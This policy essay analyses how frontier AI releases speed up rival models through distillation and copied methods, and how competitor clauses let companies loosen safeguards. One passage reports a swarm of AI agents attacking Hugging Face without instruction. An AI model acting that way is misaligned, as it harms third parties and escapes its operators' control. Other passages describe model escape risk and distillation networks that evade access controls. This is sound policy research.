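OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within three weeks of its announcement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 also did better on some shorter hacking exercises. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's later Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Three weeks is too short to build a model like GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement, so OpenAI must already have been working on it, and Anthropic's restraint could have made hardly any difference to when it was ready.

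According to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, the newer version would still lead by at least that much about 8 per cent of the time. Ten runs of each are therefore too few to show whether GPT-5.5 was as good as the newer version or worse.

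Among the followers, only GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises Anthropic's comparison, and CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about 1,000 dollars each, working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's index is more ambiguous. It places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but counting back from GLM-5.3's August launch gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced it.

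Ho (2026) judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the evidence for Epoch AI, that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. On that trend, the leading closed models would have reached its level in November 2026, and open-weight models four to seven months later, between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 was close by August, four months after Mythos Preview and seven to ten months sooner than the trend implied. Help from the leaders could explain this. But GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, so the old trend was already out of date for everybody, and an estimate based on it exaggerates how much help Z.AI needed. AISI had also warned that earlier lags did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the two jumps.

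It is also hard to say what help Z.AI could have had. According to Axios, the company trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, a form of reinforcement learning rather than copying. Reuters' Baptista and Chen write that Z.AI presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access, so the announcement of Mythos Preview at least shaped the marketing and may also have shaped the decision to train for hacking. By August, Z.AI could also have used Fable 5 for six weeks and GPT-5.5 for over three months.

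That last point weakens the experiment most. Anthropic withheld one model, but a comparable one was on sale within weeks, though with safeguards that block much hacking work. Two other weaknesses are that Anthropic has a commercial interest in how its competitors look and that GLM-5.3's CyberGym score was published with its launch. The testers also disabled the American models' safeguards for the comparison with Kimi K3, as CAISI notes, so the results show what those models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

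Even so, a company of OpenAI's size did not need Anthropic's outputs, or much notice, to reach this capability. A Chinese developer that had not been given restricted access to Mythos Preview came close to it in about four months, so withholding one model did not hold the capability back for long. Meanwhile, the leaders' models have become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately planted route in, which both OpenAI models broke into in every completed run.

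### Kimi K3, a hard case for both sides

People who think Chinese companies could manage alone point to Kimi K3, and so do people who think they couldn't.

Moonshot's model is difficult to explain as a copy. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model at its launch and nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, and its pre-training could not have come from Claude's answers. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot released it seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run quickly, which helps a company do its own research.

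It is just as hard to argue that Kimi K3 equals the American models. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks include no tests of long documents, cybersecurity or serious mathematics, and on FrontierMath's research-level problems K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, which all involved flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found K3 much more reliable than earlier open-weight models in long attacks, though it solved nothing in the hardest set.

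Distillation is a reasonable explanation for this gap, as The Decoder suggested, but not the only one. A company that trains on Claude's answers should do best at work Claude does freely for customers, such as coding and building web pages, and worst at work Anthropic's filters block, such as building exploits. Kimi K3 has that profile, but it would also have it if its developer had trained alone and concentrated on what customers pay for. The two explanations predict different results for abilities that sell badly but that no filter blocks. FrontierMath tests one such ability, and Kimi K3's weakness there fits a company following its customers at least as well as one copying Claude.

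Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not resolve the matter. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, but two models are too few to show a trend, and the gap has widened before, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Epoch AI's index puts Fable 5.1 above Mythos Preview's estimated level. That would mean Moonshot beat the December forecast by about seven weeks. But the forecast used Epoch AI's index, and Chinese models do better on Artificial Analysis's, so the result may only reflect a difference between the two indexes.

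scaling01 offers another reason for caution about apparent catch-up, which is that American companies may be holding back their best models. A rival looks closer to a leader that doesn't release. If followers were simply copying what is on sale, they would also be limited by it, and would draw closer to the released models without getting any closer to the unreleased ones.

### When a follower has several teachers

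Rivals can learn from several companies at once, a difficulty that the Mythos Preview case raises and that measurement will not remove. The US agencies' advisory accused Chinese developers of using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A follower that loses access to one company's models can turn to the others.

Suppose the worked example has three equal leaders, and the rival's weakly guarded model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk a month once it arrives. If all three leaders release, the rival's model arrives in month 6. If one withholds, the rival learns from the other two and its model arrives in month 7. If all three withhold, it arrives in month 15. Suppose also that it arrives in month 9 if two withhold.

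| Leaders that withhold | Rival arrives in | Risk avoided, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | 0 |
| One | Month 7 | 0.1 |
| Two | Month 9 | 0.3 |
| All three | Month 15 | 0.9 |

Each company can truthfully report that its own release adds only 0.1 points through the rival, because it calculates the difference it makes assuming the others release anyway. The three reports add up to 0.3 points, but the three releases together add 0.9, so two-thirds of the added risk appears in no company's report.

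The companies are identical, so an equal share is 0.3 points each. The figure is the same if they withhold one after another. The first avoids 0.1 points, the second 0.2 and the last 0.6, so a company with an equal chance of each place in the order averages 0.3. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and it still works when the companies are unequal. It is a way to divide up a joint effect, not to predict what happens if one company alone holds back, which would avoid 0.1 points as long as the others release.

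The difference a company's release makes also depends on what it expects the others to do. If the other two are already withholding, its release moves the rival from month 15 to month 9 and adds 0.6 points instead of 0.1. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had models with similar hacking ability within a month of each other, so each was close to the 0.1 case. A leading company is closer to the 0.6 case when no comparable model is on sale.

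Chinese models appeared after American companies had all released theirs, so the lags discussed above reflect the combined effect of those releases. A single company's release probably accounts for much less than the difference of two to six months between the predicted and observed lags.

### Estimates by channel and by kind of rival

The table gives a judgement of how many months sooner a comparable rival model arrives because of one generation of leading models. For each top-tier company (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), it covers the effect of the other two companies' releases. For followers such as Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax, it covers the combined effect of all three companies' releases. Nobody has measured these numbers, and a different reading of the evidence could move any of them by a month or two.

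| Channel | Top-tier peer | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Methods | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Proof of possibility | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |

Peers have their own large models and don't need a competitor's answers to match that competitor's model, as OpenAI showed in April. They benefit mainly by learning what to try. The publication of GPT-3 in 2020 may have saved Google and DeepMind about six months, but few people had expected that result. Now that all three companies pursue similar ideas with similar budgets, the usual saving is probably under two months, and often a few weeks. A surprise on the scale of GPT-3 or OpenAI's first reasoning model could still raise the saving well above the table's range.

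Followers gain most from the leader's outputs, but they still have to pre-train their own model. Smaller developers, and those that want one narrow ability, could gain more than four months. The range for methods is low because leading companies now publish little, and much of what followers use has been public for years. If a leader published its training recipe or its weights, followers would gain more than this range.

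The rows cannot be summed, because a follower that loses one channel can partly replace it with another. Overall, the leader probably advances a follower by two to six months, with about three as the best single guess. The advance could be zero if private benchmarks are the better guide, and more than six months if followers would have lacked methods they now take for granted. For a top-tier peer, it is more likely to be about one month than three.

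In the worked example, the harm from the follower's model arriving early exceeds the harm from the leader's own model once the leader's release brings the follower's forward by more than 4.8 months. The best guess for a follower is less than that, and the nine months used in the example is above the whole likely range. So the "someone else will build it" argument is mostly right about peers. For followers, it leaves out a moderate effect, most of which a single company cannot prevent while its peers keep releasing models.

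## What dependence does to release decisions and safety policies

One generation of leading models probably brings a follower's comparable model forward by about three months. That alone adds moderately to the risk. Competitor clauses in safety policies can increase it further, because they let a leader cite the follower's model as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

### From a release to weaker safeguards

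A leader could release a well-guarded model, and a follower could then train on its outputs, copy its methods or learn from it that the capability is achievable. The follower might then launch a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Seeing that anyone who wants dangerous help can get it elsewhere, the leader might conclude that its own safeguards achieve little and relax them.

In the worked example, the leader's model adds 0.02 percentage points of risk a month and the rival's adds 0.1, and the release brings the rival's model forward from month 15 to month 6. If the leader then relaxes its safeguards in month 6, so that its own model adds 0.08 points a month instead of 0.02, risk rises by another 18 × 0.06 = 1.08 points over the remaining 18 months. Together with the 1.38 points from the release itself, the total increase is 2.46 points.

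This assumes that the looser safeguards lead to new misuse. If people who would have misused the rival's model switch to the leader's, 1.08 points of harm move from one model to the other and the total stays the same.

| What the leader does | Harm through the leader's model | Harm through the rival's model | Total | Added by the leader's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not release | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
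| Releases and keeps its safeguards | 0.48 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| Releases, then loosens, and the extra misuse is new | 1.56 | 1.80 | 3.36 | 2.46 |
| Releases, then loosens, and misusers only switch models | 1.56 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 1.38 |

In the last row, the loosening adds nothing, and a developer could truthfully report that. The 0.90 points from the rival's earlier arrival remain, but a review of the loosening would not include them. The real case probably falls between the last two rows. If half of the extra misuse is new, the loosening adds 0.54 points.

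The example assumes that the leader brings the rival's model forward by nine months, which is long. If the figure is three months, the rival's early arrival adds only 0.30 points, while the loosening can still add up to 1.08. The leader's reaction to the rival's model may therefore matter more than how much earlier that model arrives.

A leader that reached 0.08 would still be more protective than the rival at 0.1, so it would meet one of OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards. Another condition is that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and meeting it would depend on how many misusers merely switch models.

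Looser safeguards can also help the next follower, since identity checks and usage limits that keep out criminals also obstruct a company that is collecting training data. In October 2024, in the update that widened its competitor clause, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against distillation attacks under its security standard for less capable models. It explained that models stored under that standard had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. This addresses harm from the distilled model itself, but not the head start that model gives a rival in building its next one.

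Anthropic has not completed the sequence so far. GovAI noted that when the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, it did not lower any existing safeguards and weakened only its commitment to add stronger ones later. But if a leader leaves its safeguards unchanged while its models become more dangerous, the effect on risk could be the same as lowering them.

### The objection that the rival's model already exists

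A developer has a strong answer to this. Attackers can already download the rival's model, and strict safeguards on the leader's model will not make it disappear, so the leader has to plan for it however it came about.

This is correct for the month 6 decision taken alone. The harm from loosening safeguards is 1.08 points multiplied by the share of the extra misuse that is new, regardless of when the rival would have arrived unaided. Attributing the 0.90 points to the loosening would count harm that resulted from the leader's decision six months earlier. If all the extra misuse comes from people switching from the rival's model, and strict safeguards inconvenience honest customers, relaxing them is reasonable even if the rival built its model entirely by copying the leader's.

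The "someone else will build it" argument does not work for the original release. In month 0 the rival's model does not exist yet. It is expected in month 6 if the leader releases and in month 15 if the leader does not. A leader that cites the month-6 model to justify releasing is therefore relying on something its own release would cause.

It also does not work for a policy that the leader adopts in advance. A developer with a competitor clause knows in month 0 that a careless follower may later allow it to loosen expensive precautions, so the risk of the release includes the chance that it will do so. If that chance is one half, and half of the extra misuse would be new, the release adds 1.38 + 0.27 = 1.65 points. The clause also gives the developer less reason to spend money on stopping distillation, since a weakly guarded copy of its model would lower its own costs. Governments have a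 similar problem with flood plains, where protecting existing houses makes sense but always doing so encourages more building.

Finally, most decisions about safeguards also affect the future. Other followers are still training in month 6, and they can learn from whatever the leader makes easier to access.

The objection is much stronger if the model the leader cites belongs to a top-tier peer. The leader's release probably sped up such a company's model by about a month at most, so taking the model as given introduces little error even in month 0.

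### What leaders say about rivals' reliance on them

Anthropic published its account of distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February 2026, and version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect the next day. The account said that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build. These claims match the first half of the sequence above, in which a leader's release leads to a comparable model with weaker protection.

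In the current version of its policy, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That definition is hard to reconcile with rival models depending on the leader's release.

The two statements could both be true if they concern different companies. In the policy, Anthropic refers to "relevant competitors" without naming them. It worries mainly that careless developers would "set the pace", which only a company near the frontier could do, and its competitor commitments apply to models that could automate AI research. Both points suggest that it means OpenAI and Google, which built their models largely without Claude.

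That reading fits the risks of automated research better than misuse. The argument for relaxing safeguards against biological weapons depends on attackers having an easier alternative. The obvious one is a follower's open-weight model, because anyone can remove its safeguards. For misuse, then, the competitors that most support Anthropic's argument are the ones the company describes as dependent.

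"Unavoidably" may also be right for most of the risk. In the example, the follower's model adds 1.80 points over two years. If the leader's release brought that model forward by three months, 0.30 of those points were avoidable and the other 1.50, or five-sixths, were not. If it brought the model forward by nine months, half were avoidable.

The risk may also be unavoidable for Anthropic but avoidable for the United States. In a 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic urged Americans "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". In the favourable scenario, as The Decoder summarised it, Washington closes the gaps in its rules on chip exports and cloud access, cracks down on distillation, and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese models now trail by four to seven months on general indexes, so Anthropic evidently thinks American choices could change when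 those models reach a given level by 5 to 20 months. That makes it hard to treat the dates as fixed, although much of the change would come from chip restrictions and no single company could bring it about.

OpenAI's policy has the same problem. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was free-riding on American work, yet its framework treats another developer's unguarded model as an outside event that would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Google DeepMind compares its models with publicly available ones without considering how developers built those models, although The Decoder reports that Google and the Frontier Model Forum have also condemned distillation. Each company could fix this inconsistency by adding a sentence to its policy on where the rival's capability came from.

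### GovAI's criticisms and the defenders' replies

In the most thorough criticism of competitor clauses, a brief from October 2025, Williams and colleagues never consider that a rival's model might derive from the leader's. The closest they come is a footnote about Meta, where they note that it weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks. It may therefore release models with weaker safeguards, and companies that compare themselves with Meta may then lower theirs. That concerns the spread of weak safeguards rather than dependence between models. Their criticisms would apply even if every developer had built its models alone, but dependence makes some of them more serious.

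Before loosening its safeguards in response to a rival's release, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that following suit would not raise the total risk. Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed such a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model required them. A company that relies on a rival's published test scores may overestimate the model's capabilities, and one that judges the rival's safeguards by how the model behaves may miss protections applied outside the model. Williams and colleagues add that commercial pressure pushes both errors toward loosening.

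Since then, government testers in the UK and the US have measured several rivals' models, including open-weight ones from Z.AI and Moonshot. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, and its safeguards are almost always weak because users can remove them. Verification is therefore easiest for open-weight followers, but the dependence problem is also largest for them. A leader can show that such a model is dangerous and poorly guarded much more easily than it can show that the model would have existed without the leader's release. Closed models remain hard to verify, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement.

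Even an accurate comparison would not establish that loosening is harmless. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay constant when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level:

- Attackers know that the competitor's risky model exists. If its dangerous abilities have had no publicity, they may try a more famous model first.
- Attackers can switch at little cost. Running an open-weight model takes hardware and skill that users of a chatbot do not need.
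- Attackers gain nothing from using both models. In practice one model may be better at planning and another at writing code, and together they can do more harm than either alone.

Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. In the example, each condition that fails moves the outcome from the last row of the table towards the row above it.

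Risks other than misuse are even less likely to stay constant. If a badly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2 per cent, and escaped models might also help one another.

They also worry that standards will loosen over time. If every company is allowed to match the least careful one, a single defector can cause standards to drop suddenly across the industry, which they call a race to the bottom. Standards can also slip gradually, in what they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If eight developers each decide that an extra 0.2 points is too small to matter, the total rises by 1.6 points, though no single decision looked serious. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of this kind of "risk creep". Dependence helps explain how a defector can have this effect, since a careless company may be near the frontier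 partly because of what more careful companies released.

They also think loosening could hurt a company in court. They draw the parallel with the asbestos mines and point out that a company that first guards against a risk and later stops can hardly claim the harm was unforeseeable.

Defenders of competitor clauses can now cite GovAI itself. Two of the people who wrote the brief reviewed Anthropic's rewritten policy in March 2026, and their view moved from "rather negative" to broadly favourable. GovAI agreed that the collective-action problem is real and found that the old policy had rewarded the wrong behaviour. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. If it had kept its promise to pause and later relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to call the added risk small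 even when it was not. Dropping the promise openly seemed better to GovAI than either of these.

Anthropic also partly addresses the boiling-frog concern. Its Risk Reports must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and that estimate does not shrink when a follower raises the baseline. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is limited. However, GovAI observed that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should be campaigning harder for it.

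### Possible repairs and their costs

One repair is to fix the baseline at a past year throughout the policy. Anthropic and OpenAI already use the AI models of 2023 and the tools of 2021 to judge whether certain abilities are dangerous, and they could use the same baseline to decide on safeguards. A follower's model could then never justify loosening those safeguards. But a fixed baseline would also ignore rivals that built their models independently. A company might spend years on precautions that protect nobody because an independent competitor offers the same help, and this problem would grow as the baseline aged. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for rivals finishing early, since a comparison with the models of 2023 doesn't show when a rival will finish.

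A provenance condition would be more selective, allowing a leader to cite a rival's model only if the rival had not built it from the leader's outputs, methods or weights. This targets the loop directly, but the available tests cannot reliably prove distillation between models of different companies. The condition would also penalise companies that investigate, because a leader that never looked for distillation could cite any model it liked. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so after a few generations almost every model might count as derived from every other. Provenance is also a poor measure of advancement, because a rival that copied might have finished on the same day without copying.

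Requiring disclosure would avoid some of these problems. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must already explain in its Risk Reports how its models compare with competitors'. It could also state whether it has accused any of those competitors of distilling Claude, and estimate how much sooner their models arrived as a result. Anthropic has the account records needed for that statement, and it could still include in its comparison any model that attackers can use.

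Developers could also count advancement when they review a release, by multiplying the monthly risk from the rival's model by the months gained and adding the result to the risk from the leader's own model. Suppose a company accepts releases that add at most 1 point of risk. If the leader in the example counts only its own model, it reports 0.48 and goes ahead. If the release brings a follower's model forward by the likely two to six months, the total rises to between 0.68 and 1.08, which exceeds the limit only near the top of the range. If the leader also expects to loosen its safeguards in month 6, and half of the extra misuse would be new, the total becomes 1.22 to 1.62 and the release fails across the whole range. On these numbers, it would be worth considering in a review what the leader will do once the follower arrives.

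OpenAI set a precedent in 2023 when it asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 would affect the pace of other developers. Such forecasts are uncertain, and a company eager to launch will prefer forecasts of a small effect. Outside evaluators could make them instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, though their task is to verify safety practices and assess alignment, not to forecast the effects of releases. Also, when followers can learn from several leading models, each release adds little to their progress, so every company could estimate its own effect honestly and still find no reason to delay. Assigning each company an equal share of the joint effect would correct this, but a company that delays on that basis loses customers for a benefit that appears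 only if the others delay too.

Anthropic's experience suggests that restricting access only partly stops rivals from training on a model's outputs. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that in September of that year Anthropic had barred companies majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions, wherever they operate. The distillation campaigns it attributed to Chinese developers continued, using access bought through resellers. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced banned accounts with new ones, and mixed its requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had used most often, so honest students and researchers now face these checks too.

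Limiting a model to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, is a stronger and more expensive measure. The developer gives up most of its revenue from the model, and everyone outside the chosen group loses the benefits. In an August letter defending open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. A hospital or small software company that is not a partner has to wait for access, while attackers may not. But if a follower will release a comparable model anyway, partners who maintain widely used software can use the months before then to fix it for everyone.

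Hiding a model's reasoning has smaller drawbacks, but it only slows a student model, because followers can still learn from summaries, finished code and grades. Customers also lose a way to check how the model reached an answer. Anthropic says it is developing changes that make outputs less useful for distillation without making the product worse for customers. If they work, they would have the smallest drawbacks of any option.

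When one leader withholds a model, followers turn to another teacher. Joint rules among leaders address this problem, which none of these measures can. In the earlier example with three equal leaders, withholding by one leader avoided 0.1 points, while withholding by all three avoided 0.9. However, agreements between competitors to delay or limit products can be illegal under competition law. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help most are legally challenging and need government support. Joint rules could also protect incumbents, raise prices and slow useful applications, and a company that stays outside the agreement gains from the others' restraint.

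Every repair that slows a leader carries a further risk, which Anthropic gives as its reason for abandoning unilateral promises. If a careful company falls behind, a less careful one may take the lead, and followers will then learn from that company. *The Voluntary Brake*, a 2026 commentary on Anthropic's rewritten policy, argues that a company can "remove itself from the frontier without removing the frontier from the world". This is close to right among companies of similar strength. In April 2026, within a month of Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model with similar hacking skills, and it would have had one whatever Anthropic did. The claim is less accurate if all the leaders hold back, because some of what other companies' models can do comes from the leaders' releases.

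### Whether slowing the leader slows its followers

If followers depend on the leader, slowing the leader should slow them too. This matters to the common argument that safety rules in the United States would give China the lead.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that the United States could regulate AI without losing the race to China. They compared China to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Chinese language models, they wrote, were at least two or three years behind American ones, and their developers relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, so Chinese progress would probably slow if innovation slowed elsewhere.

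Their estimate of the lag no longer holds. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by about four months, and the best Chinese models have since stayed within months of the American ones. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong post, collects predictions that turned out wrong, including one that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete on artificial general intelligence. It also notes that people had expected a secretive state project and were surprised when Chinese developers published their models.

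The shorter lag does not refute the claim about dependence, because a follower can depend on the leader whether it is months or years behind. If anything, the accusations of distillation since 2025 suggest a more direct kind of dependence than reading published research. But a follower three months behind needs much less help to overtake than one three years behind, so the policy conclusion is weaker even if rivals do depend on the leader.

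How much weaker depends on how the follower's speed responds. Measure capability in months of progress at the leader's normal speed, and suppose the follower is *L* months behind and has been keeping pace. The leader now slows to a fraction *v* of its normal speed. If a share *d* of the follower's speed comes from following the leader, the follower slows to (1 − *d*) + *dv*, and each month the gap closes by

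(1 − *d*)(1 − *v*)

If a leader six months ahead slows to half speed, a self-sufficient follower (*d* = 0) catches up after 12 months. A follower that depends on the leader for half of its speed needs 24 months, and one that depends on the leader for all of it never catches up. The formula overstates the leader's advantage as the gap closes, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy and must rely more on its own work.

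Nobody has measured *d*, but a rough upper figure can be derived from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A Chinese company working alone would then advance at 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent, of the American speed. Since Chinese companies have roughly kept pace, as much as 47 per cent of their speed might come from following, which would put the catch-up time at about 23 months. But this estimate assumes that following accounts for all the speed that Parrack's ratio doesn't explain. If computing power matters mainly through the size of training runs, and both sides' supplies grow equally fast, Chinese companies could stay a steady distance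 behind without copying.

In 2025 the dominant view among American developers was that slowing down would be a mistake. Amodei told ChinaTalk that February that one argument against American AI legislation, that China would "just jump ahead and beat us", was "absolutely correct". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued against this view in November. It described a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China works to catch up in chip production and is most likely to lead in applications such as manufacturing.

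Amodei changed his position in September 2026 and called for pacing the frontier, by which he meant giving developers enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could keep its lead under a coordinated plan. Neither reason concerns China's dependence, so he has not withdrawn his 2025 view that a country slowing down alone would be overtaken. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

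Opponents reject the idea that the lead would last. Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) instead praises President Trump's instincts on the subject.

Some supporters of pacing rely on dependence more directly. *America First*, an essay written soon after Kimi K3 came out, says it is very plausible that coordinated pacing of American developers would also slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. tilmanr and Schaeffer want analysts to ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, rather than how far behind Chinese models are. They separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, spying, returning researchers, and the use of American models to speed up Chinese research. This last contribution may matter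 more as AI takes over more research work, and it would decline only if Chinese developers lost access to the newest American models.

Parrack's case for pacing rests on computing power instead. The United States has about nine times as much as China, so American companies could cut their research budgets, still match the pace of Chinese research, and use the rest for safety or for running more AI. On this view, they could slow down without losing their lead even if followers are independent. The argument would weaken if a follower could close most of the gap at once by distilling American models or stealing their weights or methods, and Parrack wants companies to use the extra time to improve their security.

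How a slowdown by the leader affects followers depends on its form. Parrack defines pacing as running research below full speed while continuing to deploy models. Followers could then keep training on the leader's current outputs until they matched them, and only then would the slower flow of new models hold them back. A leader that instead delayed its releases while continuing its research would cut off new outputs at once. *America First* points out that such a leader could keep its lead while the public frontier slowed. However, the gap between what companies have and what outsiders know about would grow, at a time when internal use of AI is itself one of the main sources of risk.

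A real slowdown would be better evidence than any of these estimates. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls, the state of China's own chips, and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens, though, it will be hard to tell how much is due to lost access to American models, because Chinese developers will be short of chips at the same time.
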